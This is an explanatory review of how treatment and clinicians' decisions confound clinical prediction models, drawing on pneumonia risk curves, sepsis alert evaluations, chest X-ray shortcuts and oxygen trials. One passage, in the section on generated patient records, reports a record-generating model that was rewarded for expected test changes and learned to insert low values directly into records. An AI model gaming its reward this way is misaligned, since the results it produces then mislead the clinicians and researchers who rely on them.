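The Pittsburgh group had already planned to study patients treated outside hospital. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used data on 2,287 patients treated in hospital or as outpatients between 1991 and 1994. They predicted death, severe complications, and intensive care admission for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care was therefore counted as having a dire outcome, not as evidence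 that similar patients were at low risk.

### Did intensive care really protect the asthma patients?

The published evidence for the intensive care explanation is thin, though people often retell it as established fact. The asthma rule does not appear in the 1995 and 1997 papers, and their data included no variable for treatment, admission to intensive care, or the time from first symptoms to arrival at hospital. The explanation came from the project's doctors, and Caruana's 2017 account of what they told the team is more cautious than the 2015 paper. In that account, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, and that most asthma patients had probably gone straight into hospital, or possibly even intensive care.

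The doctors also suggested that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Earlier antibiotics could then explain some of the difference, even if asthma patients received the same treatment as everyone else after they arrived.

Collider bias from selective admission could also make asthma appear protective. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but admitted others only when it was more serious, the asthma patients in the data would be less ill on average. The models adjusted for many signs of severity, but probably not for everything the admitting doctor saw.

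Later studies of other patients give some reason to doubt that intensive care is the whole explanation. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* covers 473 people with pneumonia who also had asthma, chronic bronchitis or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of these, 47.8% went into hospital, but only 4.0% went to intensive care. Doctors admitted users of inhaled steroids to hospital about twice as often as other patients, but deaths did not differ significantly, which would fit a lower threshold for admission. However, only ten people died, and admission habits may have been different in American hospitals in the 1980s.

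*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* is more informative, because all 2,469 of its patients had severe sepsis and were in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care cannot explain this gap, since everyone had been admitted, but the patients with stable asthma might have arrived earlier, faced a lower threshold for admission, or differed in age and other illnesses. Six of the 17 patients having an asthma attack died (35.3%), but this group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

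Intensive care may well have saved many of the asthma patients in the Pittsburgh data, but nobody has shown how much of their lower death rate it explains. If they survived because they sought help early, some might do equally well with antibiotics at home, but if intensive care saved them, treating them at home would put them in danger. A hospital could not safely act on the prediction that these patients are at low risk without knowing which explanation was true.

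### Jumps and peaks in risk curves

When treatment depends on a measurement, apparent protection can give the risk curve a recognisable shape. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) use such shapes to look for confounding and for places where doctors may be starting treatment too late.

In an invented example, untreated risk rises by 5 percentage points for each milligram per decilitre (mg/dL) of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Treatment holds the risk at 15%. Doctors start treating some patients above 4 mg/dL and treat everyone by 7.

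| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Share treated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 40% | 21% |
| 6 | 30% | 15% | 80% | 18% |
| 7 | 35% | 15% | 100% | 15% |

The observed risk peaks near 5 and then falls, although higher creatinine is always more dangerous without treatment. If doctors treated nobody below 5 and everybody from 5 upwards, the observed risk would climb to almost 25% and then drop suddenly to 15%. Starting treatment at 3 would keep it at 15% from there on. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases of this kind, combining four assumptions about the benefit of treatment with either strict or loose use of a threshold. All the distortions they found were jumps or reversals of direction.

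They then examined four sets of patient records. One was the American pneumonia database from the Pittsburgh project. The others were intensive care stays from three versions of MIMIC: 24,509 from MIMIC-II, 27,349 from MIMIC-III and 76,540 from MIMIC-IV. For each, they fitted a generalized additive model:

> log-odds of death = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each *f* is the risk curve for one variable. The curves are built from many small decision trees, whose steps can show a sudden jump that a smoother method would blur. Repeating the fitting on 100 resampled versions of the data gave an estimate of the uncertainty in each curve.

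In the pneumonia data, after adjustment for the other variables, a history of chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, asthma with 20% lower odds and chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds. For a patient with an 11% risk, 20% lower odds would mean a risk of about 9%. Lengerich and colleagues report that these results hardly depend on the type of model, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of one algorithm. But the records come from the same database as the original asthma rule, so they do not independently confirm it, and they also lack a treatment variable.

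The chest pain result may have a different explanation. Cooper and colleagues list that variable as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Patients have to be alert enough to report it, so its absence from the record may partly indicate confusion or frailty.

In the pneumonia data, risk peaked at a creatinine level of about 3.5 mg/dL and was lower above 5. In MIMIC-IV, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher values, a stronger reversal than in MIMIC-III. MIMIC-IV also records treatments, including continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis that runs around the clock. Its use rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6.

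Sodium in the blood is normally between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre. In all three MIMIC versions, risk rose on both sides of this range but began to fall again at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower estimated risk than patients at 145. Treatment with water and certain electrolyte solutions increased at about 150. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

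Other distortions became weaker over time. In MIMIC-II, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble, increased from 20 to 35 mg/dL, and then levelled off. The rise was much smaller in the later data. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also faded, while one at 80 remained. The paper attributes such changes to better care, but MIMIC-III includes many of the same patients as MIMIC-II, which weakens the comparison over time.

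### How the two tests work

Lengerich and colleagues search for jumps and peaks automatically. Each curve is a series of steps, with a value *y* at each threshold *t*. To test for a jump at threshold *j*, they:

1. keep the original curve and calculate how probable it makes the observed deaths and survivals;
2. replace the part between the two neighbouring thresholds, *j* − 1 and *j* + 1, with a straight line, leave the rest unchanged, and repeat the calculation;
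3. subtract the second log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) from the first.

> T = log P(outcomes | stepped curve) − log P(outcomes | straightened curve)

A large positive T favours a jump. Suppose 25 of 100 patients just below a threshold die and 15 of 100 just above it. A stepped curve predicts 25% and 15%, while a straight line predicts, say, 22.5% and 17.5%. T is then 0.4, so the data are only about 1.5 times as probable under the step as under the line. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, T would be 4 and the data would be about 55 times as probable under the step. The paper also gives a shortcut that uses only the curve under test, but it is not exact for a logistic model because the effect of changing one curve depends on the patient's other risk factors.

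The test for a reversal begins with the slope around each threshold:

> slope at j = (y at j+1 − y at j−1) ÷ (t at j+1 − t at j−1)

The researchers discard slopes of zero and keep only the signs of the others. A rising curve gives a row of plus signs, and a peak gives plus signs followed by minus signs. They then use *changepoint detection*, a statistical method for finding where the pattern in a sequence changes, to estimate how likely a change of direction is at each threshold. They compute confidence intervals for both tests from the resampled data.

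They flag only concave reversals, where risk rises and then falls. A convex curve, where risk falls and then rises, usually has a biological explanation, because many measurements have a healthy middle range. Both too little and too much sodium are dangerous, for example. It is harder to think of a biological reason why moderately high sodium should be worse than very high sodium.

Neither test can flag asthma. A patient either has a history of asthma or does not, so there is no curve to check for a jump or a peak. The tests also miss treatments that flatten a curve without reversing it. A reader has to recognise such cases from medical knowledge, as the Pittsburgh doctors did.

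### Does treatment explain the peaks?

Few patients have extreme values, so a curve can bend at its end by chance. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their resampling shows where the estimates are uncertain. That is a reasonable answer to chance, but resampling cannot identify the cause of a real bend. The 2015 pneumonia model showed an apparent fall in risk above age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting and also suggested that people who live that long may be unusually robust, and neither explanation requires a treatment threshold.

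The patients at the two ends of a curve may also have different illnesses. Someone on long-term dialysis can live for years with a creatinine of 8 mg/dL, whereas a rise from 1 to 4 within days may mean that several organs are failing. A mixture of these patients would produce a peak at moderate values even if doctors treated everyone correctly. Lengerich and colleagues mention that models may underestimate the risk of chronic kidney disease after effective treatment, but they do not report separate curves for patients with chronic and acute disease. Separate curves would be a useful test, because if the peak disappeared among patients whose kidneys had only just failed, late treatment would be a poor explanation for it.

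Correlation between variables can also change the shape of a risk curve. A patient with very high creatinine usually has high urea as well, and an additive model divides the risk between the two curves. The creatinine curve can therefore fall even when the patient's total predicted risk does not. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing variables can change the remaining curves.

The treatment records in MIMIC-IV make the explanation more credible, but they match it only partly. Dialysis use rises at a creatinine level of 3 mg/dL, where the zone of highest risk begins, and again at 6 mg/dL, but only the second rise coincides with lower risk. The paper also describes the risk at very high creatinine as lower than at healthy levels. Dialysis can replace some kidney function, but it is hard to see how it would make patients safer than people whose kidneys work, so some other difference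 between the groups probably contributes.

Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies can establish that the thresholds cause harm, and they present their method as a way to find questions to investigate. They suggest, for example, that more patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from dialysis. Even if dialysis explains the low risk at 8 mg/dL, a doctor cannot tell from the curve whether it would help a patient at 3 mg/dL, who has less to gain and would face the same risks of bleeding and infection.

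## Do models predict illness or the clinician's response to it?

A model that uses signs that a doctor suspects an illness, such as an order for blood cultures or a call to a specialist, can predict the outcome well because the doctor has already examined the patient and reached a conclusion. But the prediction may be of little use to that doctor. If a model raises a sepsis alarm because a doctor has ordered tests for sepsis, the doctor already suspects it. Treatment markers therefore affect how to interpret a model's accuracy as well as its explanation.

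### Predicting death from billing records

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict outcomes from clinicians' actions. They used billing data for 42,896,026 stays in 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The charges list what staff did on the first day, such as two troponin tests (which detect damage to the heart muscle), a chest X-ray and a dose of aspirin, but include no test results, vital signs or notes. The model also had administrative details such as age, sex, type of insurance and source of admission.

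The table compares its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) with that of a published model that used the full records of 216,221 other patients.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of about a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the results close, which is a little generous for the predictions of death. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so the charges model ranks 11% of such pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%. But the charges model had less data. A patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed half an hour of charges, whereas the full-record model always had 24 hours of data.

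A model evidently needs no physiological measurements to predict death well, so high accuracy alone does not show that it has detected something the staff missed. But these results do not prove that full-record models rely mainly on clinicians' decisions. A patient with failing kidneys has abnormal results and also gets more tests, so a model could reach a similar accuracy from either kind of information. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose their figures as a minimum that a model should beat before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

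They also describe how a model that relies on test orders could mislead a doctor. Suppose she orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. She stops worrying, but the model still gives a high risk because she ordered the test. She may then order more tests to find out why, which changes the pattern of care that the model learned from.

### A normal blood test at four in the morning

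The time of a test can also reflect what the doctor was thinking. Using Boston data, Agniel and colleagues found that a test's timing often predicts survival better than its result does. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. For tests at 4 pm, survival was 93.0% with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with a high one. Survival differed even more with the time between tests. It was 78.9% when a normal count came less than a day after the previous test, but above 95% when an abnormal count came at least a year after it.

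Blood gas tests had some of the highest odds ratios for death of the tests in the study. (Similarly, in MIMIC-II, a missing blood gas result usually meant that the patient had no breathing tube.) Patients who had cholesterol or prostate tests, which doctors tend to order at routine check-ups, were more likely to survive than those who did not.

Whether the patient was in hospital explains some, but not all, of the effect of the hour of the test. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time, plus age, sex and race, so we cannot tell from their results how much a model with hundreds of inputs would rely on timing. They argue that analysts should treat timing as information about the patient, not as noise. This seems right for prediction, provided the model will run in a hospital with similar habits and at a similar point in the patient's care.

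### How this differs from data leakage

*Data leakage* means training or testing a model with information that would not have been available when it made its prediction. A discharge code is a common example. Developers can prevent leakage by giving the model only what staff could see at the time.

This check does not solve the problem with orders. If a doctor orders blood cultures at 10:00, the order is a legitimate input for a prediction at 10:15. But if the hospital wants a warning at 8:00, before anyone has noticed the infection, it cannot judge how well the model will do then from its accuracy at 10:15. In an understaffed hospital, the order may still be missing at 10:15 because nobody has had time to examine the patient, even though this is the kind of patient a warning would help.

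In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish leakage from three other concerns that remain even when every timestamp is correct.

| Concern | Example | Leakage? | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later information enters an earlier prediction | A discharge code | Yes | Use only what staff could see at the time |
| Clinical judgment enters the inputs | An unplanned lactate test | No | Test the model at the stage of care where staff will use it |
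| Clinical judgment helps define the outcome | The first antibiotic marks the start of sepsis | No | State what the outcome means and how staff confirm it |
| Treatment changes the outcome | Deaths after early antibiotics | No | State that the prediction assumes the care patients usually receive |

The asthma patients in the Pittsburgh pneumonia data are an example of the last concern, if intensive care did lower their death rate.

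To test how a model performs before clinicians have noticed a problem, researchers need to know when the clinicians noticed it. Hospitals do not record this directly, so researchers use a *recognition proxy*, a timestamped event that they take as a sign of recognition. Yang and colleagues discuss four types: a suspicion written in the notes, an order for a test, the start of treatment, and a formal diagnosis. Notes come closest to what the clinician thought, but staff often write them late and inconsistently. Orders have precise times, although some follow a routine protocol and imply no suspicion. Treatment usually starts later, and a formal diagnosis can lag by days.

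A nurse may also have been worried long before the first order and measured the patient's blood pressure more often as a result. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with other plausible proxies. Even then, a model's warning may come before the proxy but after the nurse became worried.

### Sepsis alerts before the first order

The best-known tests of this kind examined a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose medical record software many American hospitals use. Epic released the first version in 2018. Yang and colleagues write that Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63.

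In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis developed in 4.9% of them. The model calculated a score every 20 minutes, and the researchers compared its performance across three cut-off times. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or blood cultures as the first sign of a treatment plan.

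| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign of a treatment plan | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing, and a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other. In 84.8% of stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues note that American quality rules encourage hospitals to treat possible sepsis early. They call the problem "label leakage", but it does not fit Yang and colleagues' definition of leakage, because the orders were already in the record.

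Clinical judgment entered both the inputs and the outcome of Epic's sepsis model. The inputs included antibiotics, and according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, Epic also defined sepsis by treatment and care. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the Michigan study, explains in a TechTarget article that the model's developers set the start of sepsis at the time the physician intervened. A model trained on this outcome learns to predict when doctors will act. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments, so about half the alerts came no earlier than the onset of sepsis.

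Epic released an updated sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust with its own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. If clinicians ordered an antibiotic, lactate test or culture before the patient met the sepsis criteria, the second column of results includes only scores from before the first such order.

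| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The range therefore moved only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. A sepsis model can evidently get most of its accuracy without these orders, and a hospital cannot judge one version by the failure of another. A smaller shift in the cut-off seems unlikely to explain the contrast with the early model. In the earlier Michigan study, the typical antibiotic, lactate or culture order came only 43 to 55 minutes before the criteria, yet the AUROC fell by 0.15. The updated model also outperformed the early one at all four sites when Wong and colleagues compared them directly. However, the two studies used different definitions of sepsis, so the size of the improvement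 is uncertain.

Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection. They identified suspected infection by a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and if the model flags that patient, the flag counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot cover untreated cases, so the study cannot show whether the model finds patients whom doctors would have missed.

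The updated model can also lack data when a warning would be most useful. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A blood count is available only after staff have ordered and processed one, so the model's performance in the first hour depends partly on how quickly they respond.

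A warning that comes before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition may still come after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. At two of the four health systems, the updated model's median warning came 1.9 and 4.2 hours before that point. Clinicians reading a case description in a survey about sepsis are probably more alert to it than they would be on a busy ward, so the true gap may be smaller.

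### Why a fall in AUROC does not measure the clinician's contribution

Yang and colleagues warn against attributing the early model's fall, from 0.62 to 0.47, to the information in clinicians' orders. An earlier cut-off also changes which patients remain in the analysis, how common sepsis is among them, and how far ahead the model has to predict.

A model with no access to orders can still perform worse when tested on data from before the first order. Suppose a model uses only breathing rate, and 20% of patients without sepsis breathe fast. Of those who develop sepsis, 80% breathe fast by the time they meet the criteria, but only 40% did before the first order. The AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.60 because the patients were less ill at the earlier time. The doctor may have ordered tests because their breathing got faster.

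A third evaluation of the Epic model illustrates the effect of patient mix. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the updated version silently, so its scores could not influence care, during 198,494 visits to hospitals in the northeastern United States. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This was largely inevitable because they had already defined the start of Sepsis-3 as the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic. Performance fell slightly for a definition that starts with abnormal vital signs and organ dysfunction.

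With only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The second measure summarises what share of flagged patients have sepsis, and it tends to rise when sepsis is more common. The cut-off therefore probably left a group in which sepsis was much more common. Even without the cut-off, the AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, compared with 0.89 among all patients, 2.9% of whom had it.

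Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. The lactate result is difficult to reconcile with that conclusion, but it does not prove that the model relies on lactate orders. Their study supports the narrower conclusion that the answer depends heavily on the choice of proxy.

Kamran and colleagues summarised each stay by its highest score before the cut-off, which can also distort the comparison. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, enough time for about 15 scores, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours, enough for as many as 258. If scores were random and independent, the highest of 258 would exceed the highest of 15 about 19 times in 20, and the AUROC would be close to 0.05. A real patient's scores resemble one another, so the effect must be far weaker, but it could still help explain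 why the early model's AUROC fell below 0.5. The effect grows stronger as the cut-off moves earlier.

Counting every score separately does not show whether a model predicts illness or the clinician's response to it, because that is a test of something else. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the updated model in 31,951 stays. The AUROC was 0.86 using only the maximum score from each stay and 0.62 using every prediction. This difference is far larger than the one Wong and colleagues found between scores before sepsis and scores before the first order.

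Yang and colleagues propose a more demanding test of developers' claims that a model detects a problem before staff do. Independent reviewers read the record as it stood at successive times, without seeing the model's output or what happened next, and decide whether the evidence was enough to recognise a problem. For example, they might judge the evidence insufficient at 2:00 but sufficient at 6:00, while a surgeon might not order a scan until 10:00.

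- An alert at 1:00 is a forecast, because the evidence of a problem was not yet sufficient.
- An alert at 4:00 is ambiguous, because the problem became recognisable at some unknown time between the two reviews.
- An alert at 8:00 came after the problem was recognisable and two hours before the surgeon's order.

The reviewers must also assess patients who recovered by themselves, so that researchers can count false alarms. The model should run silently during the test, because displaying an alert might prompt the clinician's order. The design is sensible, but Yang and colleagues have not applied it to data. Expert reviewers are expensive and may disagree about when a problem became recognisable. A developer who only wants to predict a later outcome before the first order can use the simpler cut-off. Yang and colleagues say that, in either case, neither feature importance nor removing one input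 can establish how much clinical judgment contributed causally.

### Chest drains and portable X-rays

Medical images can also show signs of treatment. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often insert a tube to drain the air, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. A model trained to detect pneumothorax may therefore learn to detect the tube, which is there only because someone has already diagnosed the condition.

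*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes an earlier neural network, from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, that had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The network therefore did worse on the patients for whom a doctor would most want help. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in two collections of chest X-rays.

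Some of this gap may instead arise because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and a small one is harder to see. Researchers can test the drain's effect more directly by controlling how often it appears with the disease in the training data. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), 75% of the training images with pneumothorax contained a drain, compared with 25% of those without pneumothorax.

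Few datasets record whether a drain is present, which makes such experiments difficult. The researchers in that study had to train a second model to label drains in one collection. This model had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, and they discarded images with uncertain labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) also used automatic labels, because people had marked drains only in images that showed a pneumothorax. Labelling errors would tend to reduce the measured difference between images with and without drains, and so hide some of a model's reliance on drains.

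The type of X-ray machine can also be a marker of severity. Staff wheel a portable machine to the bedside of a patient who is too ill to go to the radiology department, and the word "portable" often appears in the image. A model can use this word as a sign of severe illness.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found evidence that a pneumothorax model internally represents signs of treatment and monitoring. An automated agent described the model's internal features and rated each from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to represent a tube or another misleading cue. It gave 24 features a tube score of at least 8. Another feature responded to image borders printed with "portable" or "upright", and another to heart monitor wires. A feature can respond to a word without influencing the diagnosis, so these descriptions identify possible shortcuts but do not measure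 their effect. Cropping the border would remove the word, but bedside images also differ in other ways, such as the patient often lying down.

### Generated patient records

Some newer models generate whole sequences of medical events. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) describes one trained on MIMIC-IV and other collections of records. It treats each test result, drug or diagnosis as a token, much as a language model treats words, and repeatedly predicts the next event and when it will occur. We could try to estimate a drug's effect with such a model by inserting the drug into a patient's record and letting the model continue.

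The team tried this with ten drug comparisons and 500 patients for each. They made two copies of each patient's real history up to a treatment decision and inserted a different treatment into each copy. The model then generated many possible continuations of both copies, and the team compared the results.

Adding insulin to a patient's record raised the simulated glucose readings that followed, although insulin lowers glucose. Doctors give insulin to patients with high glucose, and the model had learned this association. Adding vasopressors raised the simulated death rate by 6.9 percentage points for a similar reason. Steroids correctly raised glucose, and warfarin correctly raised a measure of how slowly blood clots.

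Sainsbury and colleagues count six of the ten directions as correct, but describe only four of those as recovering a direct effect of a drug on the body. The six include the vasopressor result, on the grounds that the model accurately reproduced confounding by indication. That is a fair description of how well the model matches the records, but the result would mislead a doctor deciding whether to give a vasopressor.

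Sainsbury and colleagues also shuffled the order of events in the patient's history before inserting the drug. The effect of steroids on glucose fell by half, and the effect of diuretics on potassium fell by slightly more. The false effect of insulin hardly changed. They suggest that the model uses the patient's history for real drug effects, while the insulin result reflects a general pattern in the training data. If this distinction held up, shuffling would be an easy way to tell real effects from confounded ones. However, they tested it on only three drug effects, one of them confounded, and a confounded association could also depend on a patient's history.

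They conclude that the model learned associations without distinguishing correlation from causation, and that simulations of this kind cannot replace randomized trials. They also tried to improve the simulated drug effects with further training that rewarded the expected changes in test results. The best version lost all three associations that the model had previously got right. It had learned to earn the reward by inserting low test values directly into treated patients' records, without representing what the drugs do.

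## Do randomized trials confirm the risks that records attribute to oxygen and ventilation?

In a randomized trial, patients are assigned to a treatment at random, so a doctor's impression of how ill they are cannot influence who receives it. No real hospital would assign ventilators this way, but suppose the first invented hospital ventilated a random half of its 14,000 patients. Each half would contain about 2,000 severely ill and 5,000 mildly ill patients. In the ventilated half, 1,000 patients (14.3%) would die, compared with 1,250 (17.9%) in the other half. Even with no record of severity, a researcher would correctly find that ventilation lowers the average patient's risk of death by 3.6 percentage points, whereas from the hospital's ordinary records the same researcher would find that it raises the risk by 21.5 points.

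Randomization makes δ in the omitted-variable formula zero on average for every confounder, including unrecorded ones. Weighting imitates this, as Huling and colleagues explain, but only for recorded characteristics. The groups in any single trial will still differ a little by chance, but these differences shrink as the trial grows, and the confidence interval allows for them.

This protection applies only when patients are compared by the group to which they were randomly assigned. If researchers instead compared patients in an oxygen trial by the saturation they actually reached, the patients with the worst lungs would again be concentrated among those with low saturation.

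Oxygen is the best available test case, because researchers have studied the same question in large databases and in large trials.

### The best saturation according to the records

*The search for optimal oxygen saturation targets in critically ill* (van den Boom, Hoy and colleagues, 2020) used data on 26,723 patients from eICU, a database of American intensive care units, and 8,564 from MIMIC-III. All had received oxygen for at least 48 hours. The researchers fitted a curve relating each patient's median saturation to death in hospital, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and SOFA score. In both databases, the risk was lowest at saturations of 94 to 98%.

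They then compared patients by the share of time they had spent in that range. Patients who spent 80% of the time there had an odds ratio for death of 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.43) in eICU and 0.53 (0.50 to 0.55) in MIMIC, relative to those who spent 40%. For a patient with a 35% risk of death, an odds ratio of 0.42 would mean a risk of 18%.

Other analyses place the best range slightly higher or lower. *Time spent in oxygen saturation 95–99% is associated with reduced mortality* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied ventilated patients in eICU. *Exploration of the optimal pulse oximetry-derived oxygen saturation target* (Guo, Guo and Luo, 2023) found the lowest risk at 92 to 96% among 533 MIMIC-IV patients with a severe flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A lower range is expected for this disease, but this one is still above doctors' usual target of 88 to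 92%.

Confounding could produce such results. A patient whose lungs fail on the fifth day will spend less time in the good range from then on and will also be more likely to die, whatever the target. In the MIMIC-III analysis by Gani and colleagues, mortality differed by 24 percentage points between the two oxygen strategies, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the SOFA score, which includes the P/F ratio but combines it with measures of five other organ systems. The pilot trial they were imitating had only 103 patients, too few to settle the question.

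### What happened when chance chose the target

In a talk comparing six oxygen trials, Semler (2023) summarises two small ones that had opposite results. In Oxygen-ICU, with 434 patients in one Italian unit, 12% of patients died in intensive care with a lower oxygen target and 20% with a higher one. In LOCO-2, with 201 patients who had acute respiratory distress syndrome, 44% died within 90 days with the lower target and 30% with the higher one. Five patients in the lower group also lost blood supply to the bowel, compared with none in the higher group. Randomization removes confounding, but a small trial can still be badly wrong by chance. The investigators also stopped both trials early after looking at interim results, which tends to exaggerate effects.

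Four larger trials provide clearer evidence. *Conservative oxygen therapy during mechanical ventilation in the ICU* (Mackle, Bellomo and colleagues, 2019) reports ICU-ROX, which compared two approaches in 21 units in Australia and New Zealand. In the conservative group, staff lowered the oxygen as far as they could while keeping saturation above about 90%, and an alarm sounded if saturation reached 97%. The other group had no upper limit on saturation. HOT-ICU enrolled patients with very poor lung function (median P/F ratio 117) and compared arterial oxygen pressure targets of 60 and 90 mmHg.

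PILOT, published as *Oxygen-Saturation Targets for Critically Ill Adults Receiving Mechanical Ventilation* (2022), compared targets of 90, 94 and 98%. An entire emergency department and intensive care unit switched between them every two months in random order. The largest completed trial is UK-ROX, which Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025) report in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*. In 97 British units, patients received either the least oxygen that would keep their saturation at 90% or the amount their doctors thought best.

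| Trial | Patients | Typical saturation, lower / higher oxygen | Died, lower / higher oxygen | Lower against higher oxygen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU-ROX | 965 | Average not reported | 34.7% / 32.5% | Odds ratio 1.10 (0.84 to 1.44) |
| HOT-ICU | 2,928 | 93% / 96% | 42.9% / 42.4% | Risk ratio 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11) |
| PILOT | 2,541 | 94% / 97% | 34.8% / 33.2% | Odds ratio 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |
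| UK-ROX | 16,500 | 93.3% / 95.1% | 35.4% / 34.9% | Difference 0.7 points (−0.7 to 2.0) |

The table shows deaths within 90 days, except for PILOT, which counted deaths in hospital within 28 days. The PILOT row leaves out the middle group, in which 34.0% died. The ICU-ROX groups did differ in how long patients spent at an oxygen saturation of 97% or more, with a median of 27 hours in the conservative group and 49 hours in the other.

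None of the four trials found a significant difference. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine trials with 20,447 patients and calculated a risk ratio for death of 1.01 (0.94 to 1.09). UK-ROX contributed about 80% of those patients, so the pooled result is only partly independent confirmation. The nine trials do not include ICU-ROX or HOT-ICU.

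Adjustment hardly matters in these trials. In UK-ROX, adjusting for strong predictors of death such as age and the P/F ratio moved the difference only from 0.5 to 0.7 points. We should expect this when the groups are alike to begin with.

An even larger trial, Mega-ROX, has not yet reported its main results. It has enrolled 40,000 patients in 137 units in 14 countries, according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ), which leads it.

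### Do these results contradict the curves?

A trial can find no difference even when the treatment does cause the risk seen in the records. The treatments compared may have been too similar, the patients may have differed from those in the database, or the trial may have been designed to answer a different question. All three reasons apply here to some extent.

The difference between the groups in UK-ROX was certainly small. Patients in the conservative group received 29% less supplemental oxygen, but their typical oxygen saturation was only 1.8 percentage points lower. British doctors were already using less oxygen than doctors in earlier trials. In a closely observed sample, staff also departed from the conservative protocol at some point for 42% of patients, though only for about a tenth of the time in intensive care.

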